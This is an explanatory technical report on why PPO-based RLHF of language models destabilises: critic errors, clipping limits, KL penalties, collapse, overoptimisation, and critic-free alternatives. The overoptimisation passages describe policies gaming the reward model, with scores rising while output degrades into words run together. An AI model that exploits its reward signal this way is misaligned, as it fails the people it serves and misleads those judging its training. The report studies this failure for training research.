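# Instability in PPO-based RLHF of language models, and the practice of saving and selecting checkpoints

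## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. With only that training, it tends to continue a question as a web page might instead of answering it. In RLHF, which comes later, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

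The classic algorithm for that last step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced it for reinforcement learning in general, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to text. Most later work followed the approach in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook, RLHF as of 2026 is one part of a longer process. It comes between supervised training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether an answer is right.

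PPO can improve a language model for hundreds of updates and then ruin it, either within a few steps or gradually. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training, with or without the extra state needed to resume training. Engineers keep several checkpoints because the last one may not be the best, and because they can restart a run that has gone wrong from a checkpoint saved before the problem began.

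### Four models, two of them in training

In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. PPO usually keeps three more models in memory. A typical setup is the one in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts, using open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

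| Model | What it does | What it starts as | Changes during PPO? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Samples the responses; becomes the finished product | A model fine-tuned on human-written examples | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the original probability of each token, as the baseline for measuring drift | The same fine-tuned model | No |
| Reward model | Gives a whole response one score | The fine-tuned model with a new scoring layer, trained on human comparisons | No |
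| Critic (or value model) | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | The reward model | Yes |

The reward model is trained on human choices between two responses to the same prompt. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because the loss depends only on this difference, a single score has no meaning on its own. A difference of 2.0 corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. Huang and colleagues then shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

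This setup uses a lot of memory. In *Lecture 4* of his RLHF course, Lambert estimates that each of the four models takes about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter policy in 16-bit precision, or 56 GB in total, excluding the optimiser's memory.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy samples a response to each, called a rollout. The reward model scores every rollout. The program then compares the policy's probability for each token with the reference model's and subtracts a penalty for the difference from the reward. It uses the resulting rewards and the critic's predictions to compute an advantage for each token, which measures how much better the token turned out than the critic predicted. Several gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages, lower the probability of tokens with negative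 ones, and correct the critic's predictions. The updated policy then responds to the next batch of prompts.

Huang and colleagues trained on a million responses in about 1,950 rounds, each making four passes over a batch of 512.

**The reward and the KL penalty.** The reward model gives one number for a whole response, but PPO needs a reward at every token. Lambert writes the usual solution as

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) - \beta k_t & \text{if } t = T \\ -\beta k_t & \text{if } t < T \end{cases} \qquad k_t = \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

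Here t indexes the tokens of the response, and T is the index of the last token. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the response tokens before token t, and $a_t$ is the token the policy sampled at position t. $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights θ, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The program computes $k_t$ once, when the policy samples the response, and holds it fixed for the rest of the round.

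A single $k_t$ can be negative, but the sum of $k_t$ over a response, averaged over many responses, estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The amount subtracted is therefore called the KL penalty, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

Suppose a 40-token response scores 2.0 and its log-ratios $k_t$ add up to 12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.6 and the total reward is 1.4. If the log-ratio is the same for every token, it is 0.3, and each token's penalty is 0.015. The last token also receives the score, so its reward is 2.0 − 0.015 = 1.985.

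Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, write that the penalty discourages the policy from settling too early on one way of answering and keeps responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the InstructGPT experiments of 2022, coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results with human raters, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) settled on 0.05, and on 0.0325 for its larger reward models, on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit. A value that suits one project may not suit another, because β converts nats into reward points and each reward model has its own scale. Researchers have also disagreed about how much the penalty matters. Zheng and colleagues found it critical to stability in their 7-billion-parameter runs, while the Anthropic researchers whose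 earlier work they cite used a coefficient of 0.001 and saw little effect.

**The advantage.** A response of 40 tokens with a good score may contain thirty indifferent tokens and a few that made the difference. The critic helps to sort them. At each state it predicts the reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, and the program compares successive predictions. The standard method is generalised advantage estimation, which comes from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015):

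$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \qquad\qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

The critic's prediction error at token t, $\delta_t$, is the reward received there plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one. After the last token there is no further reward to predict, so the new prediction counts as zero. The estimated advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, adds up the errors from token t onwards, with l counting the tokens ahead and later errors given less weight. The discount factor γ lowers the value of later rewards; Huang and colleagues set it to 1, which means no discount. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 the advantage is only the error at token t, which is steady but wrong wherever the critic is wrong. At λ = 1 it is the total reward actually received from token t onwards minus the critic's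 prediction, which removes that bias but is much noisier.

Suppose that in the 40-token response the critic predicts 1.5 just before token 39 and 1.7 just before token 40. The surprise at token 40 is 1.985 − 1.7 = 0.285, and at token 39 it is −0.015 + 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.185. With the common setting of γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the advantage of token 39 is 0.185 + 0.95 × 0.285 ≈ 0.456. The response went better from token 39 on than the critic predicted, so the update will make that token more likely in that position.

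At λ = 0.95, the reward at token 40 enters the advantage of token 1 with a weight of 0.95^39, or about 0.14. The final score therefore affects the advantages of the first tokens mostly through the critic's predictions for the tokens in between, and errors in those predictions carry over into the policy's update.

**The clipped objective.** Rollouts are costly, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio and limits what the policy can gain by changing it:

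$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right] \qquad\qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all tokens in the batch, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch, and ρ is the probability ratio. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit; ε is commonly 0.1 or 0.2. Training maximises J, or equivalently minimises the loss −J.

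Suppose token 39 had a probability of 0.20 when the policy sampled it, and its probability is 0.26 after two gradient steps. The ratio is 1.30, above the limit of 1.2. The unclipped term is 1.30 × 0.456 = 0.593, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.456 = 0.547. PPO uses the smaller term, which is the clipped one. That term stays the same if the probability rises further, so its slope is zero and the token adds no further gradient in this round.

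Clipping removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has already moved too far in the direction the advantage favors. If the advantage had been negative, a ratio of 1.30 would mean that a bad token had become more likely. The minimum would then select the unclipped term, so the gradient would still push the token's probability back down. A bad token stops contributing to the gradient only when its ratio has fallen below 0.8.

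According to *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range, but it does not prevent the move. All tokens share the same weights, so an update driven by other tokens can push one token's ratio well past the limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore describes the clipped objective as an approximation to a trust region (a bound on how far one update may take the policy) that requires much less computation.

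Clipping also does not account for changes made in earlier rounds, because each round resets $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ to the latest policy. A token whose probability rises by the permitted 20% in each of ten successive rounds ends up about six times as likely as before. Only the KL penalty measures this cumulative drift, because it compares the policy with the frozen reference model. In the example, the reference model gives token 39 a probability of about 0.148. If the policy samples the same token in the same position after the update, the log-ratio will be 0.56 instead of 0.30, and the penalty will nearly double, from 0.015 to 0.028.

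**The critic's error.** The critic trains alongside the policy, on the squared difference between its predictions and what the round turned up:

$$L_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\right)^2\right] \qquad\qquad \hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\mathrm{old}}(s_t)$$

φ stands for the critic's weights, $V_{\mathrm{old}}$ for its prediction at the time of sampling, and $\hat{G}_t$ for the improved estimate that serves as its target. At token 39 the target is 0.456 + 1.5 = 1.956, and the squared error is 0.456², about 0.21. The formulas in Zheng and colleagues use the rewards actually received as the target, which here would give 1.97. Implementations commonly add the two losses, with a coefficient on the critic's part that Lambert puts at 0.5 to 1.0 in typical set-ups and that Huang and colleagues set to 0.1.

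Most implementations also rescale the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before the policy update. The worked figures do not include this rescaling, which changes the size of the steps and affects how the loss curve should be read.

### The variant without a critic

Much recent work on instability uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO without a critic. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps the probability ratio and the clipping. If implementers use a KL penalty, it is a separate term in the loss instead of part of the reward. The publisher Manning says in its summary of a textbook chapter on these algorithms that such methods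 are making generalised advantage estimation less central to language models.

Findings about GRPO therefore apply to PPO if they concern the ratio, the clipping, or how the policy generates its own training data, but not if they concern noise in group averages. GRPO has no critic, so researchers cannot use it to study critic failure.

### Why a falling loss does not show progress

In supervised training, a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, and a falling loss on held-out examples means that the model is getting better at the task. In PPO, a falling loss is not a reliable sign of improvement, for several reasons. One is that the policy generates its own training data, so every update changes what the next update will learn from. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) attributes the danger of large steps to this dependence: a step that is too large may collapse the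 policy's performance, while one that is too small wastes samples. After a bad step, the policy trains on its own bad text, whereas a supervised model would still have good examples in its next batch.

The score is also only a reward model's estimate of what people would prefer, and that estimate is least reliable on text unlike anything the people compared.

The loss does not measure performance. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, explains that the loss has the right slope only for the policy that sampled the data. After the first step, it has no further connection to how well the policy does, and minimising it on one batch can make performance "crater; in fact, it usually will." This warning is about the plain policy gradient, which lacks PPO's clipping, but PPO's loss does not measure performance either. At the start of each round all ratios equal 1, so the policy's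 objective is the average advantage. Rescaling makes that average zero, so the policy loss starts every round near zero regardless of how well the model performs.

A smoothly falling loss is poor evidence that PPO training is going well. In 2023 experiments by Zheng and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, the training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human raters nor GPT-4 found the answers correspondingly better. Lambert's monitoring table lists a decreasing policy loss as a healthy sign and a loss that diverges or becomes an invalid number as an unhealthy one. The unhealthy sign is more useful, because an exploding loss is good evidence of trouble.

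### Collapse, overoptimisation and ordinary variation

A curve that turns the wrong way can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

In a collapse, the policy rapidly stops producing usable output, and the run does not recover without intervention. Recovery is hard because PPO trains the policy on responses it generates itself. Once nearly every sampled response is broken, the reward model has almost no good ones to score highly, and the advantages mostly rank broken responses against each other. The gradient then contains almost no information about how to produce fluent text again.

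Overoptimisation is usually slower and harder to see on the reward curve, because the reward model's score continues to rise while true quality falls. Huang and colleagues (2024) observed this in two of their four runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, which ended with a KL divergence of around 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for 85 nats subtracts 4.25 points of reward, but the scores had risen enough to outweigh the penalty, and both runs finished with a higher total reward than the others. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the overoptimised text consisted of words run together without spaces. The reward model of that size was weak to begin with, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which may be why Huang and colleagues describe the problem only for the smallest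 models.

The literature does not clearly separate the terms "collapse" and "overoptimisation". Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" for a policy that has found fixed patterns which win high scores, which this report calls overoptimisation. The difference matters in practice because someone watching only the reward would notice a collapse but would let an overoptimised run continue.

Ordinary variation is the noise in any healthy run. If the scores of single responses have a standard deviation of 2, the average over a batch of 512 will vary by about 0.09 from sampling alone, so a dip of that size between two rounds is no sign of a problem. With 64 responses, the average will vary by about 0.25. Evaluation scores on a small set of prompts are noisy for the same reason.

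Variation between seeds is larger and more serious. A seed is a number that sets a run's random choices, such as the order of the data and the tokens sampled. Huang and colleagues' four 1-billion-parameter runs shared their code, data and settings but used different seeds, which affected the fine-tuned model and the reward model as well as the PPO stage. Two became overoptimised and two did not. Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a single run, good or bad, is not enough to judge whether a recipe is stable.

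## How the critic and the policy update destabilise training

A PPO run can fail even with an accurate reward model. The policy is trained on advantages, which depend on the predictions of a critic that is still being trained. Clipping limits how much each sampled token can improve the objective, but it does not firmly limit how far a round of training moves the policy as a whole.

### How a bad critic spoils the policy

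The 40-token response from the earlier example has a total reward of 1.4. Suppose that responses to the same prompt earn 1.0 on average. An accurate critic would predict 1.0 at the start. At λ = 1, where the advantage is the reward received minus the prediction, the first token would get an advantage of +0.4. But if the critic overestimates the remaining reward by 1.0 at every token, starting with a prediction of 2.4, every token gets an advantage of −1.0, and the update makes the response less likely even though it is better than average.

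Suppose the critic overestimates the reward for a prompt, predicting 2.4, and the advantage is the reward minus this prediction. A response with a reward of 0.6 gets an advantage of −1.8, and a better response also gets a negative advantage if its reward is below 2.4. The critic's error does not change which response ranks higher, but PPO makes both less likely. When PPO lowers the probability of a sampled token, that probability passes to the other tokens at the same position, mostly to those that were already likely. The policy therefore moves towards text outside the batch, which the reward model has not scored.

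At λ = 1, an error in the critic's prediction would not change the average policy update if data were unlimited. PPO subtracts the same prediction from the return whichever token the policy samples, so the error's effects cancel over many samples from the same state. Real batches often contain only one response per prompt, so the error remains as noise. The problem is worse below λ = 1, because the advantage also includes predictions for later states, which depend on the sampled token. Errors in those predictions bias the average update, and more data does not remove the bias.

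The updated policy then produces somewhat different text. The critic learned from the responses of earlier policies, so its predictions are less reliable on the new ones, and the next round's advantage estimates are worse. Further training may correct the critic only slowly. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, in the critic's target for a token 100 places before the end. Nearly all the rest of the target comes from the critic's own earlier predictions, so errors in them partly carry over into the new target.

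*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the critic's loss rose sharply before or as the models collapsed. That timing fits the feedback loop between the critic and the policy but does not prove that the critic starts it, since a policy failing for some other reason would also raise the critic's loss.

Normalising the advantages in each batch corrects part of the critic's error. In the example, the critic's estimate is 1.4 above the true average. If it is 1.4 too high on every prompt, every advantage is 1.4 too low, and subtracting the batch mean restores the +0.4. But if it is 1.4 too high on half the prompts and 1.4 too low on the rest, the errors average to zero, and subtracting the mean does not correct them.

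Dividing by the standard deviation does not help either. If the advantages would have a standard deviation of 0.5 with an accurate critic, the critic's errors raise it to about 1.49. The good response then gets a normalised advantage of −1.0/1.49 = −0.67, whereas an accurate critic would have given it 0.4/0.5 = +0.8. Many poor responses to the prompts that the critic underrates get positive advantages. Normalisation removes an error common to the whole batch, but not one that varies between prompts or within a response.

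### Long responses and a critic copied from the reward model

Errors that vary with position matter most in long responses. One source of these errors is the usual practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. Both models output a number for a piece of text, but the reward model was trained to score finished responses, not partial ones.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied the consequences in models that reason at length before answering (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, mainly on competition mathematics. A program gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and they used no KL penalty. Under plain PPO, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy on held-out problems also fell.

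The program that checked the answers did not favour short ones, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that the copied critic gave low values to early positions, where the response was least complete, and higher values to later ones. Each prediction therefore tended to exceed the one before, which inflated the advantage of the token between them. Earlier tokens accumulated more of this inflation.

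This can shorten responses. Suppose that responses are 100 tokens long and earn 0 on average, while the critic's prediction rises by 0.01 per token, from −0.99 before the first token to 0 before the last. At λ = 0.95, continuing at token 30 gets an advantage of about 0.19, because λ gives later increases in the prediction less and less weight. Stopping at token 30 and still earning 0 would get an advantage of 0 − (−0.70) = 0.70. The update therefore favours stopping, even though both choices earn the same reward on average. At λ = 1, both would get an advantage of 0.70.

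Before PPO began, Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic on the rewards those responses actually received. They saved this critic and loaded it at the start of later runs. They also changed PPO itself, setting λ to 1.0 for the critic's targets, so that the final reward counted in full at every token, and to a lower value for the policy's advantages, to reduce noise.

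During pre-training, the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast part as the critic finding the right range of values, and the slow part as learning which tokens help. Stopping too early lowered accuracy. After 100 steps of PPO, runs with 50, 100 and 150 steps of critic pre-training scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school competition. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps, but the test has only a few dozen problems, so the lower score may be partly noise.

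*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept both changes and added five more, again on Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems solved. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Method | Yuan and colleagues | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without critic pre-training | not reported | 11 |
| Full method without separate λ values | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
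| Method without a critic | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

The runs in the two columns differ in more than the method, so only comparisons within a column are fair. In both columns, PPO fails until the critic is repaired, and then outperforms the critic-free alternative. *VAPO* also reports no crashes, with peak scores of 60 to 61 in three repeated runs. The evidence is strong for this model and task, but both papers come from the same group at ByteDance, so neither independently confirms the other.

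One addition in *VAPO* makes the policy's λ depend on response length: λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length). λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response, so the final reward keeps some influence over a long response. Without this addition, the score fell from 60 to 45.

In ordinary RLHF, which has shorter answers and a learned reward model, how the critic is initialised seems to matter less. Zheng and colleagues initialised the critic of their 7-billion-parameter model from either the reward model or the supervised model, and the runs converged to similar results. Pre-training the critic did make early training steadier, and they recommend it instead of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate.

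The evidence on λ for the policy conflicts. Yuan and colleagues got 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and only 29.4% at 1.0. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences about dialogue and found that reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. One likely reason is length, since replies of a few dozen tokens leave a critic much less noise to remove than reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Another is the critic's quality, since a lower λ helps only if the critic's predictions are good, and Yuan and colleagues had pre-trained theirs.

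*Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) attributes the move away from critics to the difficulty and cost of training an accurate one at the scale of language models, and proposes a critic that reasons in text before it gives a value. *EasyPPO* (2026) identifies two further problems. Engineers often discard responses that exceed the length limit, and doing so for both the critic and the policy changes what the policy optimises. Rewards are also much noisier in some cases than in others, and the noisy cases can dominate the critic's gradient. *EasyPPO* proposes discarding overlong responses only when training the policy and adjusting the critic's loss for noise, while leaving PPO's policy update unchanged.

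*S3AC* (October 2026) combines a better starting point for the critic with continued training and uses the critic to help choose prompts, in experiments with models of up to 397 billion parameters. Critic failure remains unresolved, and *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) examines another form of it, "value flattening".

### Why clipping does not bound the whole step

Even with an accurate critic, stability also depends on how far the policy moves in response to the advantages. The clipped objective includes a probability ratio only for the token sampled at each position, not for the tens of thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary.

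Suppose that at some position the sampled token has a probability of 0.20, a second token 0.79 and a third 0.01. An update driven by other parts of the batch leaves the sampled token at 0.20 but moves the other two to 0.40 each. The sampled token's ratio is 1, so its term in the clipped objective does not change. Yet the third token is now 40 times as likely as before, and the next round of responses will often contain it. Every update also changes the model's answers to prompts outside the batch, and no ratio measures the size of those changes.

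The limit is weaker still because clipping takes effect late. All ratios equal 1 at the start of a round, so the first gradient step is never clipped, however large it is. In later steps, clipping sets a token's gradient to zero, but the optimiser can keep moving the weights in the old direction. Adam and AdamW, the optimisers in common use, follow a running average of recent gradients, and at the usual setting each new average retains 90% of the old one. If every gradient became zero, the following steps would be roughly 90%, 81% and 73% as large as the last one, and so on, adding up to about nine more steps of that size. In practice other tokens keep supplying gradients, but a token's probability can continue to drift after clipping has removed its own gradient.

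Clipping made little difference, however, when Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B and Pythia-6.9B on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. It affected on average less than 5% of the loss per batch, and switching it off for both policy and critic did not hurt the reward curve. When they also removed the ratio, with λ at 1, performance if anything improved slightly. PPO's designers had in mind policies that start from random weights. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model instead starts so close to sensible behaviour, and concentrates its probability on so few tokens, that destructively large updates are rare.

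Both points can be true, because clipping is rarely triggered in a healthy run with small steps, and in a run that is going wrong, the changes that matter may not trigger it. The 5% is an average over training, so a few rounds could have had far more clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues also took their final figures from the checkpoint with the highest test reward, so a later decline would not have affected those figures. A low share of clipped tokens is therefore weak evidence that a run is safe, and a smaller learning rate limits the step more directly than a smaller ε. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that changing the clipping range had little effect and that clipping did not stabilise training as the KL penalty did.

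The clipping range matters in long reasoning because it slows the growth of rare tokens. A limit of 20% lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 in a round, while a token at 0.90 has no effective limit. As a result, the policy can lose its variety, a problem called entropy collapse (entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread). *VAPO* raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.20 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.80. With the old limit, the score stopped at 46 instead of 60. *VAPO*'s plain PPO set-up took 16 gradient steps per round, in one pass over the data, which gives the ratios more opportunity to change than a single step would.

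### Settings at which runs collapsed

Lin and colleagues give the most detailed record of PPO tuning among these studies, in an appendix. They used OpenLLaMA-3B and a public set of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses to make the start of training more stable, then searched over the learning rate, the KL coefficient β, the number of passes over each batch and the batch size, but many runs still collapsed.

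Their clearest result concerns the penalty coefficient β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as expected from a weaker penalty. Below 0.05, the models collapsed before reaching the highest possible reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. This pattern held across more than 20 independent runs.

The best setting was right next to the settings that failed. Tuning β for the highest reward therefore brings it closer to values that fail, and a change of data, seed or reward model may shift the point where failure begins. The value 0.05 applies only to their reward scale, as with any β.

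Training was unstable with batches of 128 responses per round and with batches of 2,048, so Lin and colleagues settled on 512. They do not explain why those two sizes were unstable. A small batch gives noisy advantages and a noisy batch mean. The large batch may have caused instability by requiring too many gradient steps per round. Their final configuration divided each batch into groups of 32 and passed over it twice, which makes 32 steps for 512 responses. If they kept the groups at 32 throughout, a batch of 2,048 meant 128 steps before the policy sampled new text, all on responses from an increasingly outdated policy.

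They also tried to fix the critic by raising its learning rate, lowering it, and changing it every ten batches, but neither stability nor the final reward improved significantly. This counts against the idea that the critic simply learns too slowly or too quickly. If the critic is trained mostly on its own earlier predictions, or starts out biased, changing its learning rate does not remove the error. Lin and colleagues got further by restarting runs from a saved model with a fresh critic, but the restarted runs soon collapsed again.

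### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest way to intervene is to change the rewards. Zheng and colleagues subtracted the mean from each score, divided by the standard deviation and clipped the result to between −δ and δ. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 2 and a δ of 0.3, an extreme score of 6 becomes 3 after normalisation and 0.3 after clipping. If the critic had predicted 0, clipping reduces its squared error from 9 to 0.09, so a single odd response can no longer shift the critic's predictions far or produce a huge advantage.

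However, the cut-off removes any difference between scores above 0.6. In their tests, dividing by a running standard deviation without the cut-off did not help. Clipping at 0.3 kept training stable for a time, but KL divergence and the other measures kept rising, which they took as a sign that the run would fail later. They advise a looser limit together with other constraints. Clipping the advantages had a similar effect to clipping the rewards, and several such changes could conflict when combined. Normalisation also changes the effect of β. If the program divides the scores by 2 before it subtracts the KL penalty, the same β makes the penalty twice as large relative to the scores.

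A low learning rate limits the policy changes that clipping misses, including changes to the probabilities of unsampled tokens and to behaviour on prompts outside the batch. It also gives the critic more data for each unit of change in the policy. Lin and colleagues found that a rate of 0.000001 gave the best compromise between learning and stability when they trained all the weights. Zheng and colleagues used half that rate for the policy and about three times the policy's rate for the critic. They sampled 128 responses at a time, a size that had been unstable for Lin and colleagues, so copying one setting without the others is risky.

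LoRA (low-rank adaptation) limits the update in another way. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to selected weight matrices, with each correction being the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, so the update can change the model in far fewer directions. Lin and colleagues write that LoRA may reach a higher reward than full training because the fully trained models collapse before reaching their best reward. Their LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times higher and made four passes over each batch instead of two. This suggests that LoRA tolerates more aggressive training settings, but the comparison was not controlled.

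Rewarding the policy directly for higher entropy is a less reliable option. Zheng and colleagues got it to work only with a carefully chosen limit on the bonus, and changing that limit by 10% was enough to make training fail. They preferred the KL penalty, which worked at least as well and was much less sensitive to its settings.

The final recipe, PPO-max, combines the measures that had worked best separately. It normalises and clips the rewards using running statistics, adds the KL penalty at each token, and pre-trains the critic. It also caps the overall size of each gradient, clips the critic's loss, trains only on recent responses, and mixes in some ordinary next-token training to preserve the model's general abilities.

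With this recipe, Zheng and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps without a collapse. Human raters preferred the English PPO-max model to its supervised starting point on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the starting point on 5%; for helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. The policy therefore improved while training remained stable. Because the long run tested the whole combination, it cannot show which parts were necessary. In their shorter comparisons, penalties on KL divergence or entropy were the only constraints that kept training stable for long. They also say they aimed more for stability than for the best possible final model.

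### Training without a critic

If the critic is so hard to train, one option is to do without it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues recommend for RLHF, samples k responses to each prompt and compares every response with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Here $R_i$ is the total reward of response i, including the KL penalty. Suppose four responses earn 1.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. The last three average 0.6, so the best response gets an advantage of +0.8, whereas the faulty critic gave it −1.0. The comparison uses fresh responses from the current policy in every round, so it cannot fall out of date. Because it leaves out the response's own reward, it does not bias the average update, but it is still noisy when k is small.

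Dropping the critic removes the loop described above, along with the position errors that shortened responses in the reasoning experiments. It also frees the memory used by one large model, but requires more sampling. On the same test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, RLOO with four responses per prompt beat the dataset's reference summaries 77.9% of the time with Pythia, compared with 67.6% for PPO. For dialogue with Llama, the rates were 64.1% for RLOO and 32.0% for PPO.

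The second gap probably overstates the advantage of RLOO. In the Llama dialogue runs, the PPO model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO and 39.1 for a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, λ = 1 and no clipping. Replies that short suggest that something went wrong in the PPO run. A biased critic combined with a λ below 1 could be the cause, though Ahmadian and colleagues did not test for this. Their study supports RLOO as a simpler method that works well on short responses, but it is weaker evidence on how RLOO compares with PPO that has a well-trained critic.

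The training signal no longer distinguishes between tokens, so a single wrong step in a long argument is penalised no more than the correct steps around it. This seems to matter little for short answers but may matter more for long reasoning. That would fit the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose repaired PPO solved 48.8% of AIME problems, against 38.9% for GRPO, when responses could run to 16,000 tokens.

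GRPO shares these strengths and weaknesses and adds some of its own, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four responses score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the best gets an advantage of 1.41. If they score 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99, the best also gets 1.41, although the scores are almost equal. If all four score the same, as often happens when a program marks answers right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) lists later variants that address these problems: DAPO changes the sampling to avoid groups with identical scores, and Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation and a related bias from response length.

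GRPO removes the critic, but other failures remain. A bad update still degrades the next batch of samples, and the policy can still exploit errors in the reward model. GRPO's ratio clipping has the same limitations as PPO's, and entropy collapse affects both methods.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes further and gives up sampling during training. It uses the human comparisons directly. For each pair, it minimises

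$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response to prompt x and $y_l$ the rejected one. There is no critic, no advantage, no ratio to clip and no separate reward model. The data stay the same throughout, so a bad update cannot spoil the next batch, and much of the instability of PPO disappears. The cost is that DPO in this form gets no feedback on the text that the changed policy now writes. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues it came close to RLOO for dialogue with Llama, at 61.9%, and well behind it for summaries, at 66.6%.

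DPO can still damage a model because its loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' log-ratios. Suppose β = 0.1 and the log-ratio falls to −10 for the preferred response and −30 for the rejected one. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.13, which looks like success, but the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. The probability has moved to responses outside the dataset, and those responses may be good or bad.

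DPO also still requires choosing when to stop training. Lin and colleagues trained DPO for up to three passes over the data and evaluated the model every half pass. The loss on held-out comparisons was lowest after one pass, but the reward on held-out prompts was slightly higher after half a pass than after one.

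## When the sampling and training software disagree

PPO's formulas treat the policy as a single distribution, both when it generates responses and when it is trained. In large runs, separate programs usually handle sampling and training, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This sampling-training mismatch, which many papers call training-inference mismatch, can destabilise a run on its own.

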